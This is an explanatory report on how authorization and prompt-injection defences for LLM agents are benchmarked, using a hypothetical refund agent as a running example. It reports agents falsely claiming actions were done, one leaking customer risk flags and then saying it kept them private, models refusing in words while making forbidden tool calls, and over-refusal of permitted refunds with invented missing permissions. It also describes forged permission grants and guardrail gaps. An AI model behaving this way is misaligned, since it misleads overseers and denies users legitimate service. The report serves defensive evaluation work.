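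The low scores in the first row don't measure the models' judgement. Without the label or the list, a model receives identical input in both halves of a pair, so it can pass only by chance. But the missing information does reflect a real weakness in how developers build agents. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source agent systems, including OpenClaw, and found that none gives the model a stable user identity or a list of what the user may do. The shop should check what its own model receives before attributing a poor score to the model.

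With both kinds of information, the models refused 86% of forbidden requests, up from 40%, but the share of permitted requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63%. In a sample of 500 permitted requests that weren't completed, the model objected in 22% that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and in 12% wrongly claimed that a permission was missing. The test itself probably caused some of the other failures. For example, some runs ended at the five-turn limit, and excluding them raises the completion rate with both kinds of information from 62.9% to 66.7%.

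Some refusals were also correct only by accident. In a sample of 500 forbidden requests that the models had not carried out, about 10% of the replies had nothing to do with permission. Most of these falsely reported that the action was complete. A refund agent that did this would pass the test because no money moved, even though it told the assistant that the refund was on its way.

### What a perfect policy engine would add

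Siu and colleagues also calculated that if a policy engine outside the model blocked every forbidden call, the share of pairs with both halves right would rise from 49% to only 63%, because the engine can stop a forbidden refund but can't make the model request a permitted one.

The effect varies greatly between models. Grok 4.20 carried out most forbidden requests and got 17.0% of pairs right by itself, but would get 78.5% with the perfect check, the highest score of the ten models. GPT-5.4 refused nearly everything forbidden and many things that were permitted, so it would stay at 33.3% even with the check. If the shop trusts its policy engine, it may do better with a model that seems too willing when tested alone.

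That depends on the engine having the facts it needs. A list of permissions is enough to decide what a user may do. When a document's author matters, the engine also needs information about which text led to the call, and the calculation assumes it has this. The test software never carried out any calls, so these results cover requested actions, not breaches.

### AuthorizationPairs

Jing and colleagues built AuthorizationPairs to test the reviewer that allows or blocks an action, separately from the agent that proposes it. The benchmark has 50 scenarios. Each presents the same fully specified operation, such as a refund with its amount and recipient, in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it. The two permitting contexts often grant permission in different ways, so a reviewer may recognise one and miss the other.

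Three people with security experience labelled all 200 contexts independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the others by discussion. When a reviewer allows an operation, the software carries it out in a local environment, and separate checks confirm the result by reading account balances, files or signatures. A wrong approval therefore results in a breach, although any money involved is simulated.

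Forty scenarios made up the main test, giving 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests:

| Reviewer | Breaches (of 80) | Permitted actions completed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
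| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard is the content-safety guardrail that never received the authorisation policy. The other rows compare complete set-ups with different prompts and output limits, so they don't rank the underlying models.

Two reviewers got everything right on this part of the benchmark, but a second part distinguishes them. It contains 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide access requests with code and supply the correct answers. On the 1,215 requests set aside for testing, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, Safeguard 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%.

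Most of Safeguard's errors were false denials (174). Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request, letting a user view a folder when he owned only a document inside it. This kind of error would also be easy to miss in a refund policy, where permission to return one item doesn't cover the whole order.

### Failed reviews that look like denials

A reviewer can also stop an action without making a decision about it. Jing and colleagues' software blocks an operation whenever it cannot read the reviewer's reply. This is a sensible default, but it makes a reviewer that gives unreadable replies look strict.

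They found the problem when they asked reviewers to explain their decisions in a structured format, listing the policy's requirements and the evidence for each. In three repeated runs, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 requests. Qwen3.5-27B, with extended reasoning turned off, gave none on 48 to 50. The software could not read these replies because they broke the format's rules, not because they were cut short.

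The researchers then kept the same prompt but forced the output to follow the format. The first run with Qwen3.5-9B shows the effect most clearly:

| Reply requested | Breaches (of 80) | Permitted actions completed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Decision with reasons | 0 | 10 | 125 |
| Decision with reasons, format enforced | 0 | 71 | 0 |

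The last two rows both show zero breaches. But when the format was not enforced, the reviewer denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests, and the other 58 failed because its replies were unreadable. That run doesn't show whether the reviewer would have allowed those 58. In one of the repeated runs, enforcing the format raised breaches from one to six, because the reviewer's wrong approvals took effect.

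The shop's log should therefore record whether the reviewer denied the refund, returned something unreadable or didn't answer in time. If most blocks come from failed reviews, the engineers need to fix the output and rerun the whole test before anyone can judge the reviewer.

### Requests gained and lost after a repair

A repair can raise the number of completed requests and still harm some customers. In the first run, moving from the plain decision to the enforced format raised that number from 60 to 71. The reviewer accepted 13 requests it had previously refused, but refused two it had previously accepted. One of those two was a $75 refund to the original card, under an active delegation that allowed refunds of up to $100.

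Jing and colleagues repeated this comparison three times on each of two models. Five of the six runs had both gains and losses, and the net change ranged from three fewer completed requests to 27 more. Only the net gain of 27 was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some of these losses may have little to do with the repair. Qwen3.5-9B completed 57, 41 and 71 requests in three runs with the plain format and nothing else changed. Before blaming a repair for a lost refund, the shop should run the old and new versions several times each to see whether the request fails consistently.

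Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a set of permitted requests that every new version must still complete. The shop's set might include an ordinary refund to card 4417 and a refund requested by an authorised assistant, each paired with a matching request that is forbidden. A new version that failed to complete either permitted refund would not pass, even if it improved elsewhere.

### The price of a second reviewer

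Jing and colleagues used their reviewers' saved decisions on the 1,215 OpenFGA and Cedar requests to calculate the effect of adding a reviewer when every reviewer must approve. Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval, but it also vetoed 171 permitted requests. The number of permitted requests approved fell from 757 to 586 out of 767.

A second reviewer could be worthwhile if a wrong approval is extremely harmful, but the test makes it look more useful than it would be in most shops, because more than a third of the test's requests were forbidden. If only 1% of the shop's requests were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, then in 100,000 requests the second reviewer would prevent about two wrong approvals (1,000 × 1/448) and refuse about 22,000 permitted requests (99,000 × 171/767). A wrong approval would have to do roughly 9,900 times as much harm as a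 wrong refusal to justify using the second reviewer. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single wrong approval in the test.

A second reviewer is more useful when the first is weak. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight more permitted requests. Using Qwen3.5-27B alone would have worked even better, since it made the same single wrong approval and approved 109 more permitted requests than the two together.

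### Deny Without Disabling

The reviewers in AuthorizationPairs faced fixed requests, and nobody tried to mislead them. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combined paired scoring with attackers who know the defence. It studied teams of agents that share information, where one agent may be allowed to use a protected value in a way that another is not.

Zhang and colleagues pair two rates. Denied disclosure is how often a forbidden use of a protected value happens, and authorised supply is how often the system completes the required, permitted use. For a single pair, let D be 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the system completes the permitted use and 0 otherwise. The score is (1 − D) × A, so it is 1 only when the system gets both right. They score each pair before averaging because a system could otherwise earn a good average by blocking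 everything in some scenarios and allowing everything in others.

In the main experiment, each of 32 scenarios contained two values of the same type, one that an agent had to include in its output and one that it had to leave out. Similarly, nothing about card numbers 4417 and 9023 shows which one may receive the refund. The attacking models knew the defence procedure, received feedback after each try and had up to 10 or 24 rounds. They controlled untrusted text but could not alter the policy or the code that enforced it.

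Zhang and colleagues compared three defences, with 576 runs for each of two kinds of attack. These are the results with 24 rounds:

| Defence | Forbidden value disclosed | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Removes values by type | about 12% | 0% |
| Reviewer knows which value is permitted | 2.1% to 2.8% | 96.5% to 97.1% |
| Same, and code deletes the forbidden value | 0% | 99.5% to 99.7% |

On the paired score, the first defence never protected the forbidden value while supplying the permitted one, although it looks mediocre but useful when judged only on disclosure. The most complete defence had no disclosures in its 2,304 runs across both round limits.

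That count of zero disclosures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the code deletes exact copies of the value and the scoring counts only exact copies, so it would miss a disclosure in another form. More usefully, the deletion hardly ever interfered with the permitted use, even when an informed attacker tried to confuse it with the forbidden one. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues changed how the control recognised protected records in different formats. Forbidden actions became less common in 22 of 40 comparisons and more common in eight.

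The paper also tests permission that changes while agents are working, as when the customer withdraws her assistant's authorisation. Agents that relied on a stored copy of the old policy took a forbidden action in 120 of 240 runs. Agents that reread the current policy took only one forbidden action and completed all 120 actions that were now permitted. Adding a check on the policy's version prevented that one error but let only 83 of the 120 permitted actions through. The shop would probably benefit most from looking up the authorisation immediately before each refund.

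### Unclear and falsified evidence

All three benchmarks use invented organisations, and the exact scores depend on the organisation. When Siu and colleagues built a second set of pairs around a hospital, giving the models the relevant permissions still helped. But the models got only 39% of the hospital pairs about users' roles right, compared with 52% at the consulting firm. On pairs about a colleague's document and the session's permissions, they got 64% right at the hospital and 50% at the consulting firm. The shop should write pairs from its own rules and use the published scores only as a rough guide to what can go wrong.

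The evidence is also clearer than a real shop would have. In *SudoBench*, one correct field decides each case. The field's format may also help the models, because labels for trusted authors are plain email addresses, while labels for outsiders often include a note such as "origin unverified". A real customer might write that her son "usually deals with this", which may or may not authorise him to request a refund. Even with carefully written evidence, Jing and colleagues' annotators recorded notes on how they had interpreted 67 of the 200 contexts.

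An attacker might also forge the evidence. Siu and colleagues put a false author label or a false grant of permission inside a document and left the genuine information in its proper place. The models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants. The forgeries were very simple. A model that resisted all 15 forgeries of one type could still have a true failure rate of up to 18%.

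Better judgement can't solve this problem if the forgery is good enough. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves that a check reading only text can distinguish a forged record from a genuine one only as well as the statistical difference between them allows. If the two are identical, the check must treat them the same way and will get one wrong. The same limit applied to the models in *SudoBench* when they had no label or list.

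The paper studies coding agents that shorten long conversations by replacing them with a summary written by a model. A check may then read the summary as if it were the user's own words. This happened at all 1,108 points where the researchers recorded such a replacement in Claude Code and Codex. They built a check that reads the user's authenticated messages instead, and with it no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs.

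The shop can apply the same idea by keeping authorisations in a database that customers and their emails cannot change. It can add a third version to each pair, in which the assistant presents a convincing message from the customer but the database contains no authorisation. The agent should refuse that refund however genuine the message looks.

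## Scoring a breach and identifying which layer stopped it

Before a forbidden refund becomes a breach, the model requests it, the policy engine decides on it, the payment system accepts or rejects it, and the money reaches a card. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a test of a payment agent, records such steps as separate events because a single success rate would mix them up. A request may not lead to a payment, since the test's simulated bank rejects a transfer if the account is short of funds. A payment may not be a breach either, because the policy permits some recipients. The shop should therefore record a redirected refund as a breach only when the test ledger shows money on a card such as 9023.

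### Replies, requests and judges' opinions

The agent's reply is a poor substitute for the ledger when scoring a breach. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models with simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden arguments. In about 4,500 runs, the prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. In 219 of those runs, the model still made at least one forbidden call, even though its final reply was a refusal.

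When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, so a model may sometimes have made the call first and refused afterwards, which would not reverse an action such as issuing a refund.

Refusals in a chat without tools also do not reliably predict what an agent will do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of each harmful request, one in plain chat and two with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

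Counting requested calls is better, but it measures the model and not the control. Cartagena and Teixeira scored each call before their policy software could block it, and no model requested significantly fewer forbidden calls with the software on. Counting these requests as breaches would miss the software's effect. It blocked the calls and, with a neutral prompt, cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

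A low rate of forbidden requests can also come from a model that rarely uses its tools. Of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. A shop that chose Command R for its low rate might get an agent that often fails to look up orders.

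A language model that judges transcripts can be wrong too. In the payment study, one judge found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes and the other found 64.4%. Code that reads the ledger avoids this problem, but it misses breaches that the ledger doesn't record.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, describes a breach involving a refund. The agent noticed internal risk flags on the customer's profile and reasoned that it must not reveal them. It then listed them in its message to the customer, and afterwards stated that it had kept them private. The breach was the disclosure in the message, so no money moved.

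A person or a model has to read such messages. Baek and colleagues used a model and made its task easier by asking it narrow factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key. The model also checked what the agent had passed to the email tool, so it did not have to rely on the agent's description of what it had done.

### How the definition of harm changes the result

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how much scoring depends on what counts as harm. In some of its tasks, a coding agent must upload a status report from a sandbox without network access, so a program outside the sandbox, the mediator, delivers the requests that a guard has approved. In the attacks, planted text tells the agent to do something extra, such as adding a secret to the report.

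Each run had its own fake secret. The researchers recorded everything that arrived at two simulated services, one approved and one not, and compared the files before and after the run. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either service, if the unapproved service received anything at all, or if the agent added or changed a protected file. They did not use the controls' own logs to score harm. Their larger experiment gave these results:

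| Controls | Attacked runs with harm (of 36) | Ordinary runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 24 |
| Same, with a check on what the request contains | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all harm, but it also stopped every ordinary task that needed the network. The mediator made those tasks possible again, but the guard checked only where a request was going, so the mediator delivered secrets to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". If they had defined harm as contact with an unapproved service, the fourth row would show zero harm.

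The shop could make a similar mistake by defining a breach as a refund to the wrong card. Its test would then miss a $350 refund to the correct card.

A definition of a breach is of little use if the observer can't detect what it describes. In a separate experiment with 72 runs, the scoring software searched for the secret in several forms but missed three disclosures, which the researchers later found by decoding the messages. The original scores showed that the guard reduced harmful runs from five of six to two of six, but the corrected scores showed a reduction from six of six to four of six. The shop's observer is also limited, because a ledger of card refunds won't show that the agent issued a $120 gift card.

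Some runs end without a usable result. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa used a guard that included a model reviewer, whose replies were sometimes unreadable. With the guard as the only restriction, four of the eight attacked runs they could score were harmful, and four more had no score, so the true count was between four and eight of 12. Counting the four unscored runs as successful blocks would have given the lowest count in that range, the one most favourable to the guard. Unreadable reviews similarly looked like denials in AuthorizationPairs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation in business agents, also separates technical failures, such as replies cut short and blocks by the model's provider, from refusals.

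Singh and Srinivasa ran small experiments with one local model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt, so the results are better evidence about measurement than about which control is best.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a control

An attack success rate counts the attacks that worked, so it doesn't show what stopped the others. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, sorts outcomes into four classes:

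- the model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task
- the model starts on the attack and then stops of its own accord
- the model goes along with the attack, but a control blocks it
- the attack succeeds

Han's evidence is a copy of every exchange between the agent and its model, made at a gateway that neither the agent nor the attacker controls.

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each pay the wrong card in 5 of 100 attempts. In the first, the model refuses 90 attempts and the policy engine blocks 5 of the remaining 10. In the second, the model refuses 20 and the engine blocks 75 of the remaining 80. The attack success rate is the same, but the shop should worry much more about the first engine, which let through half of the forbidden requests it received. If the shop switched to a more compliant model, that engine would receive many more of them.

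Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, reduce the split to one number:

guardrail share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

Suppose the shop puts a guardrail in front of the model and runs 100 attacks. The guardrail blocks 30, the model refuses 45 of the 70 that reach it, and the other 25 end in a breach. The guardrail's share of the stopped attacks is 30 / (30 + 45), or 40%. Reporting only "75% of attacks stopped" would suggest that the guardrail stopped all 75.

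The share doesn't show how many breaches the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused some of those attacks anyway. If the shop repeats the test without the guardrail and records 35 breaches, the guardrail prevented about 10, not 30. The share also depends on the order of the layers. A guardrail in front of the model has the first chance to stop each attack, while a policy engine behind it receives only the calls the model makes, so the engine's share may be small even if it never makes a mistake.

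Testers can usually calculate the share without new runs. In the pipelines that Zhang and colleagues studied, a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so software can find the blocks by exact match and no attack counts twice. Only the model's own refusals require a judge.

### Why one guardrail's share was 0%, 45% or 99%

Zhang and colleagues calculated the share for WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images. These were chat systems without tools, but the same accounting works for agents. Each row describes sets of 100 harmful requests:

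| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A typical results table would list all three settings as the same guardrail tested on the same models with the same harmful requests.

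The result was 0% because the guardrail never received the request. In a related test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they arrived as plain text and none when they arrived as images. It blocked no harmless images either, so its decision on images was always the same. Calling this a detection rate of zero would be misleading, because the guardrail had no request to assess.

A model's own refusals can hide a gap in its guardrail. With one model, a text-only guardrail and one that also reads images looked about equally safe, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100. The text-only guardrail produced none of those 91 refusals, while the image-reading guardrail produced 99 of its 100. With a more compliant model, attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, about as often with text-only guardrails, and 2% of the time with the image-reading guardrail.

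The 99% resulted from the evaluators' test setup. Their attacks disguised a harmful request, and the test software kept both versions and gave the guardrail the original, which no guardrail has in real use. Attack success was 1% with the original, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received the disguised version. Relative to no guardrail, the guardrail reduced attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the original, but by only 9 to 20 points when given the disguised version.

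This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues traced it to a reference implementation that stores each prompt in a single field and so can't separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They found similar hazards in other released code, but the only inflated result they could identify was in their own measurements. The shop's test records might include a field such as "goal: refund to card 9023". If the software passes that field to the reviewer along with the customer's message, the reviewer will do far better than it would with real customers.

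### Protection without recorded enforcement

A policy can also appear to work because the model reads it and complies. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reanalysed a public collection of runs in which agents loaded add-on instructions containing an attack. Some runs used one of four policy settings, which called for user confirmation, no network access, a code audit before execution, or a second look at the plan. No attack succeeded in the 520 runs with a policy (130 per setting), while 47% succeeded in 360 roughly comparable runs without one.

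None of the 520 records contains a sign that the network block or the other measures were enforced, such as a permission error or a refused connection. In 86 of them, the agent's output or the judge's explanation mentions the policy, which never happens in the 1,342 runs without one. The settings file for every run had the sandbox switched off, and the published material includes no code that would enforce the policies.

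Bhatti and Vaddina conclude only that the records are "consistent with" the agents recognising the attack and declining. They are right to be cautious, because a working network block would also leave no trace if the agent never tried to connect. These runs are not evidence that the four measures can stop an agent that does try.

The distinction matters because an attacker can influence what a model recognises. In the same collection, Bhatti and Vaddina simulated an attacker who knew which model was the target and chose among existing attack templates. Against this attacker, GPT-5.4 flagged the attack in 3.0% of runs, down from 22.6%.

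The shop can tell which explanation is right by running the same attacks with the policy still in the agent's instructions but the policy engine switched off. If there are still no breaches, the model was enough to stop these attacks, and the test has shown little about the engine. The shop can test the engine directly by using a script, without the model, to send it a refund request that the policy forbids.

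### The undefended agent and the ordinary customer

The shop needs results with and without the control, and with and without an attacker. These invented figures continue the guardrail example, with 100 sessions for each:

| Sessions | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: breaches | 35 | 25 |
| Ordinary: refunds completed | 97 | 89 |
| Ordinary: breaches | 2 | 2 |

The guardrail prevents 10 breaches per 100 attacks and stops 8 in 100 honest customers from getting their refund. Neither figure can be read from the right-hand column alone. The last row shows that the agent sometimes breaks the rules even when nobody is attacking it, and that this guardrail doesn't help.

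For the undefended runs, the shop should switch off only the control under test and keep the model, instructions, tools and attacks the same. These runs show whether the attacks work at all. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's comparisons, the attack on a protected file never succeeded even without restrictions, so it was as uninformative as the office tasks in the Progent test. It is better to keep all the attacks and report which ones ever succeeded without the control than to drop those that fail at first, because an attack that works occasionally may fail in both of two tries.

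A poorly matched baseline can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. For each policy setting in *False Floors*, 30 of the 130 runs had no undefended counterpart, and another 30 used attacks that never succeeded without a defence. When Bhatti and Vaddina also matched how the agent ran, such as in one turn or several, only ten informative runs remained. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 31%.

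Ordinary tasks show whether a control also blocks legitimate work. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that let the mediator deliver only a few exact messages. It stopped both attacked uploads, but also both honest ones, because a line break in them was written differently from the one in the rule. A version that accepted either form stopped the attacks and let the honest reports through. Without the honest uploads, the two rules would have looked equally good. In all four runs under the stricter rule, the agent claimed that it had published the report, so a tester reading only its replies would have missed the problem.

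The number of completed tasks can also hide differences between sets of controls. In the 72-run experiment, only two of six ordinary runs passed a strict check under each set, mostly because the agent had formatted its reports badly. Yet one set refused two legitimate actions and another refused ten. The shop should therefore count false denials as well as completed refunds.

None of the tasks in the joint test by Singapore and Korea involved an attacker. The 12 tasks included handling a refund, answering a question about a late delivery and writing public help pages from internal records. Each institute built its own test software and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. The researchers scored whether the agent did the job (correctness) separately from whether it handled sensitive data properly (safety).

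They also dealt with agents that appear safe because they don't get far. If an agent never sends the email that might have leaked a password, the question about that email counts as "not applicable" instead of a pass. Baek and colleagues report that in Korea's runs of its own tasks, one model met about 80% of the safety criteria that applied, but 19% of the criteria never applied.

Only 15% to 58% of runs met every criterion for both correctness and safety, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. Some agents did the task correctly but not safely. In the delivery task, a customer presses the agent for details about the supplier that it isn't allowed to share. This is mild pressure, hardly an attack, and a real shop will have many such customers. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe.

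A breach rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the breach rate in ordinary use. If the refund agent reveals risk flags to 10% of ordinary customers and 12% of attackers, the attacks are not the main problem. Both rates should come from the same test software, because the two institutes got different results from the same tasks. On the Singaporean tasks, the best model met every criterion in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's.

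## Counting attempts and estimating the security margin

Suppose one supplier reports that attacks on its refund agent succeed 2% of the time, and another reports 18%. The two agents could be equally secure if the first supplier counted every message and the second counted customers who got through within ten messages. The shop has to know what each supplier counted before it can compare the agents or estimate how either would fare against a persistent attacker.

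### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, for certain goals and under certain conditions. Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying chances, which it doesn't if one attacker had ten tries and the other had one. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its chance accurately. A larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either kind.

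One of their examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time and an established attack 31%. They collected 392 responses to each harmful request for their own attack and had a scoring model pick the most promising, but collected only one response for the established attack. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 is about 98%. The two success rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

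Simply repeating a request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to another Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

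Errors by the judge can make equally secure systems look different. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a test reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of successes the judge recognises × α) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes × (1 − α))

In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The shop needs both of the judge's error rates for each agent it compares, at least for breaches that the payment ledger can't confirm or rule out.

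The goals also have to be actions that the policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" requests about political activities from one published test and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A tester who counts a permitted $150 refund to the original card as a breach is not measuring the security of the shop's agent.

### The chance of a breach over many attempts

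If each attempt has a chance p of causing a breach, it fails with a chance of 1 − p. For independent attempts these chances multiply, so all m attempts fail with a chance of (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each independent attempt has a success probability p of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% for ten attempts, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still make a breach almost certain if an attacker can keep opening new chats.

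Real attempts often don't follow this formula. In its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI gave the attacker five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to holding the user's files to ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be practically 100%.

The most likely explanation is that the chance of success differs between cases. For example, if attacks never worked in a fifth of the cases and worked on 71% of attempts in the rest, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. In CAISI's results, attacks succeeded far more often than average for some goals and far less often for others, though the results don't establish this particular split.

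The benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. The attack success rate was 4.7% on the first attempt, 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

So applying the formula to an average rate overstates how often repeated attacks succeed across all cases. It can also understate the danger in the weakest case, where a sensible attacker would concentrate. The shop should repeat the attacks and report a rate for each forbidden outcome, instead of extrapolating from single attempts. CAISI also points out that the goals differ in severity. Stealing and deleting a user's files has a low success rate in its results, but does much more damage than sending a harmless email.

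### What a test with no breaches can rule out

When a test finds no breaches, the success rate is 0%, but the true chance of a breach may be higher. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical risks. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit. If the true chance is p, then n independent attempts all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

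(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true chance were higher than the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would find no breaches.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to published safety tests. With 520 harmful requests and no harmful responses, the bound is 0.57%. A bound of 1% takes 299 requests, and 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. The same bound at 95% confidence would take 59.

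The shop can combine the two formulas to find how likely a breach would be if p were as high as the bound allows. For m future attempts after n clean ones, the result is 1 − 0.05^(m/n):

| Clean, independent attempts | Upper bound on p | Breach in 10 tries, at that bound | Breach in 1,000 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
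| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 5% |

After 300 clean attempts, the shop still can't rule out that the agent would almost certainly fail within 1,000 tries, though p may be far below the bound or even zero. To rule out a breach chance above 5% in 1,000 tries on this kind of evidence alone, the shop would need about 58,000 clean, independent attempts.

Limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make shortens the required test. The test needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attack it has to cover, so an agent that locks a customer out after ten suspicious requests needs only about 584 test attempts with no successes for the same assurance about that customer. The limit has to work across accounts, because an attacker with a hundred accounts and ten attempts on each would otherwise get 1,000 attempts.

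Clean results also do not distinguish well between low breach rates. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean attempts are about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If a supplier claims that an update halved an already tiny breach rate, a test of this size cannot confirm or refute the claim.

### Attempts that depend on each other

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts in the same session rarely are. Suppose the 300 clean attempts came from 30 testers who each sent ten messages. If one tester's story about a closed account fails, nine rewordings of it will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where all ten messages in a session succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much information as 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound per message rises from 1% to 9.5%.

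The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per session. The correlation ρ is 0 if attempts in the same session are no more alike than attempts in different sessions, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number:

| Correlation within sessions | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper bound |
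|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur warns that putting an effective number into the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. But when every attempt fails, the results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate ρ. The shop could estimate it from tests of the undefended agent, or assume a high value.

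A simpler approach is to count sessions. Thirty sessions without a breach give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of ten-message sessions that end in a breach. The bound requires the sessions to be independent, but it needs no assumptions about the messages within them. This approach also suits adaptive attackers. Kaur counts an attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the last. Another trial needs a different tester or a fresh run of an automated attacker, with nothing passed on from the first.

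The effect of dependence varies widely. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of language models that review an agent's actions before they run, used 31 test cases from 17 tasks. These were equivalent to between 21 and 31 independent cases, depending on the model and setting. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found much stronger dependence when a model rated the same item repeatedly. Ten ratings were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Asking a judge model ten times whether a reply disclosed a risk flag would therefore add little to asking it once.

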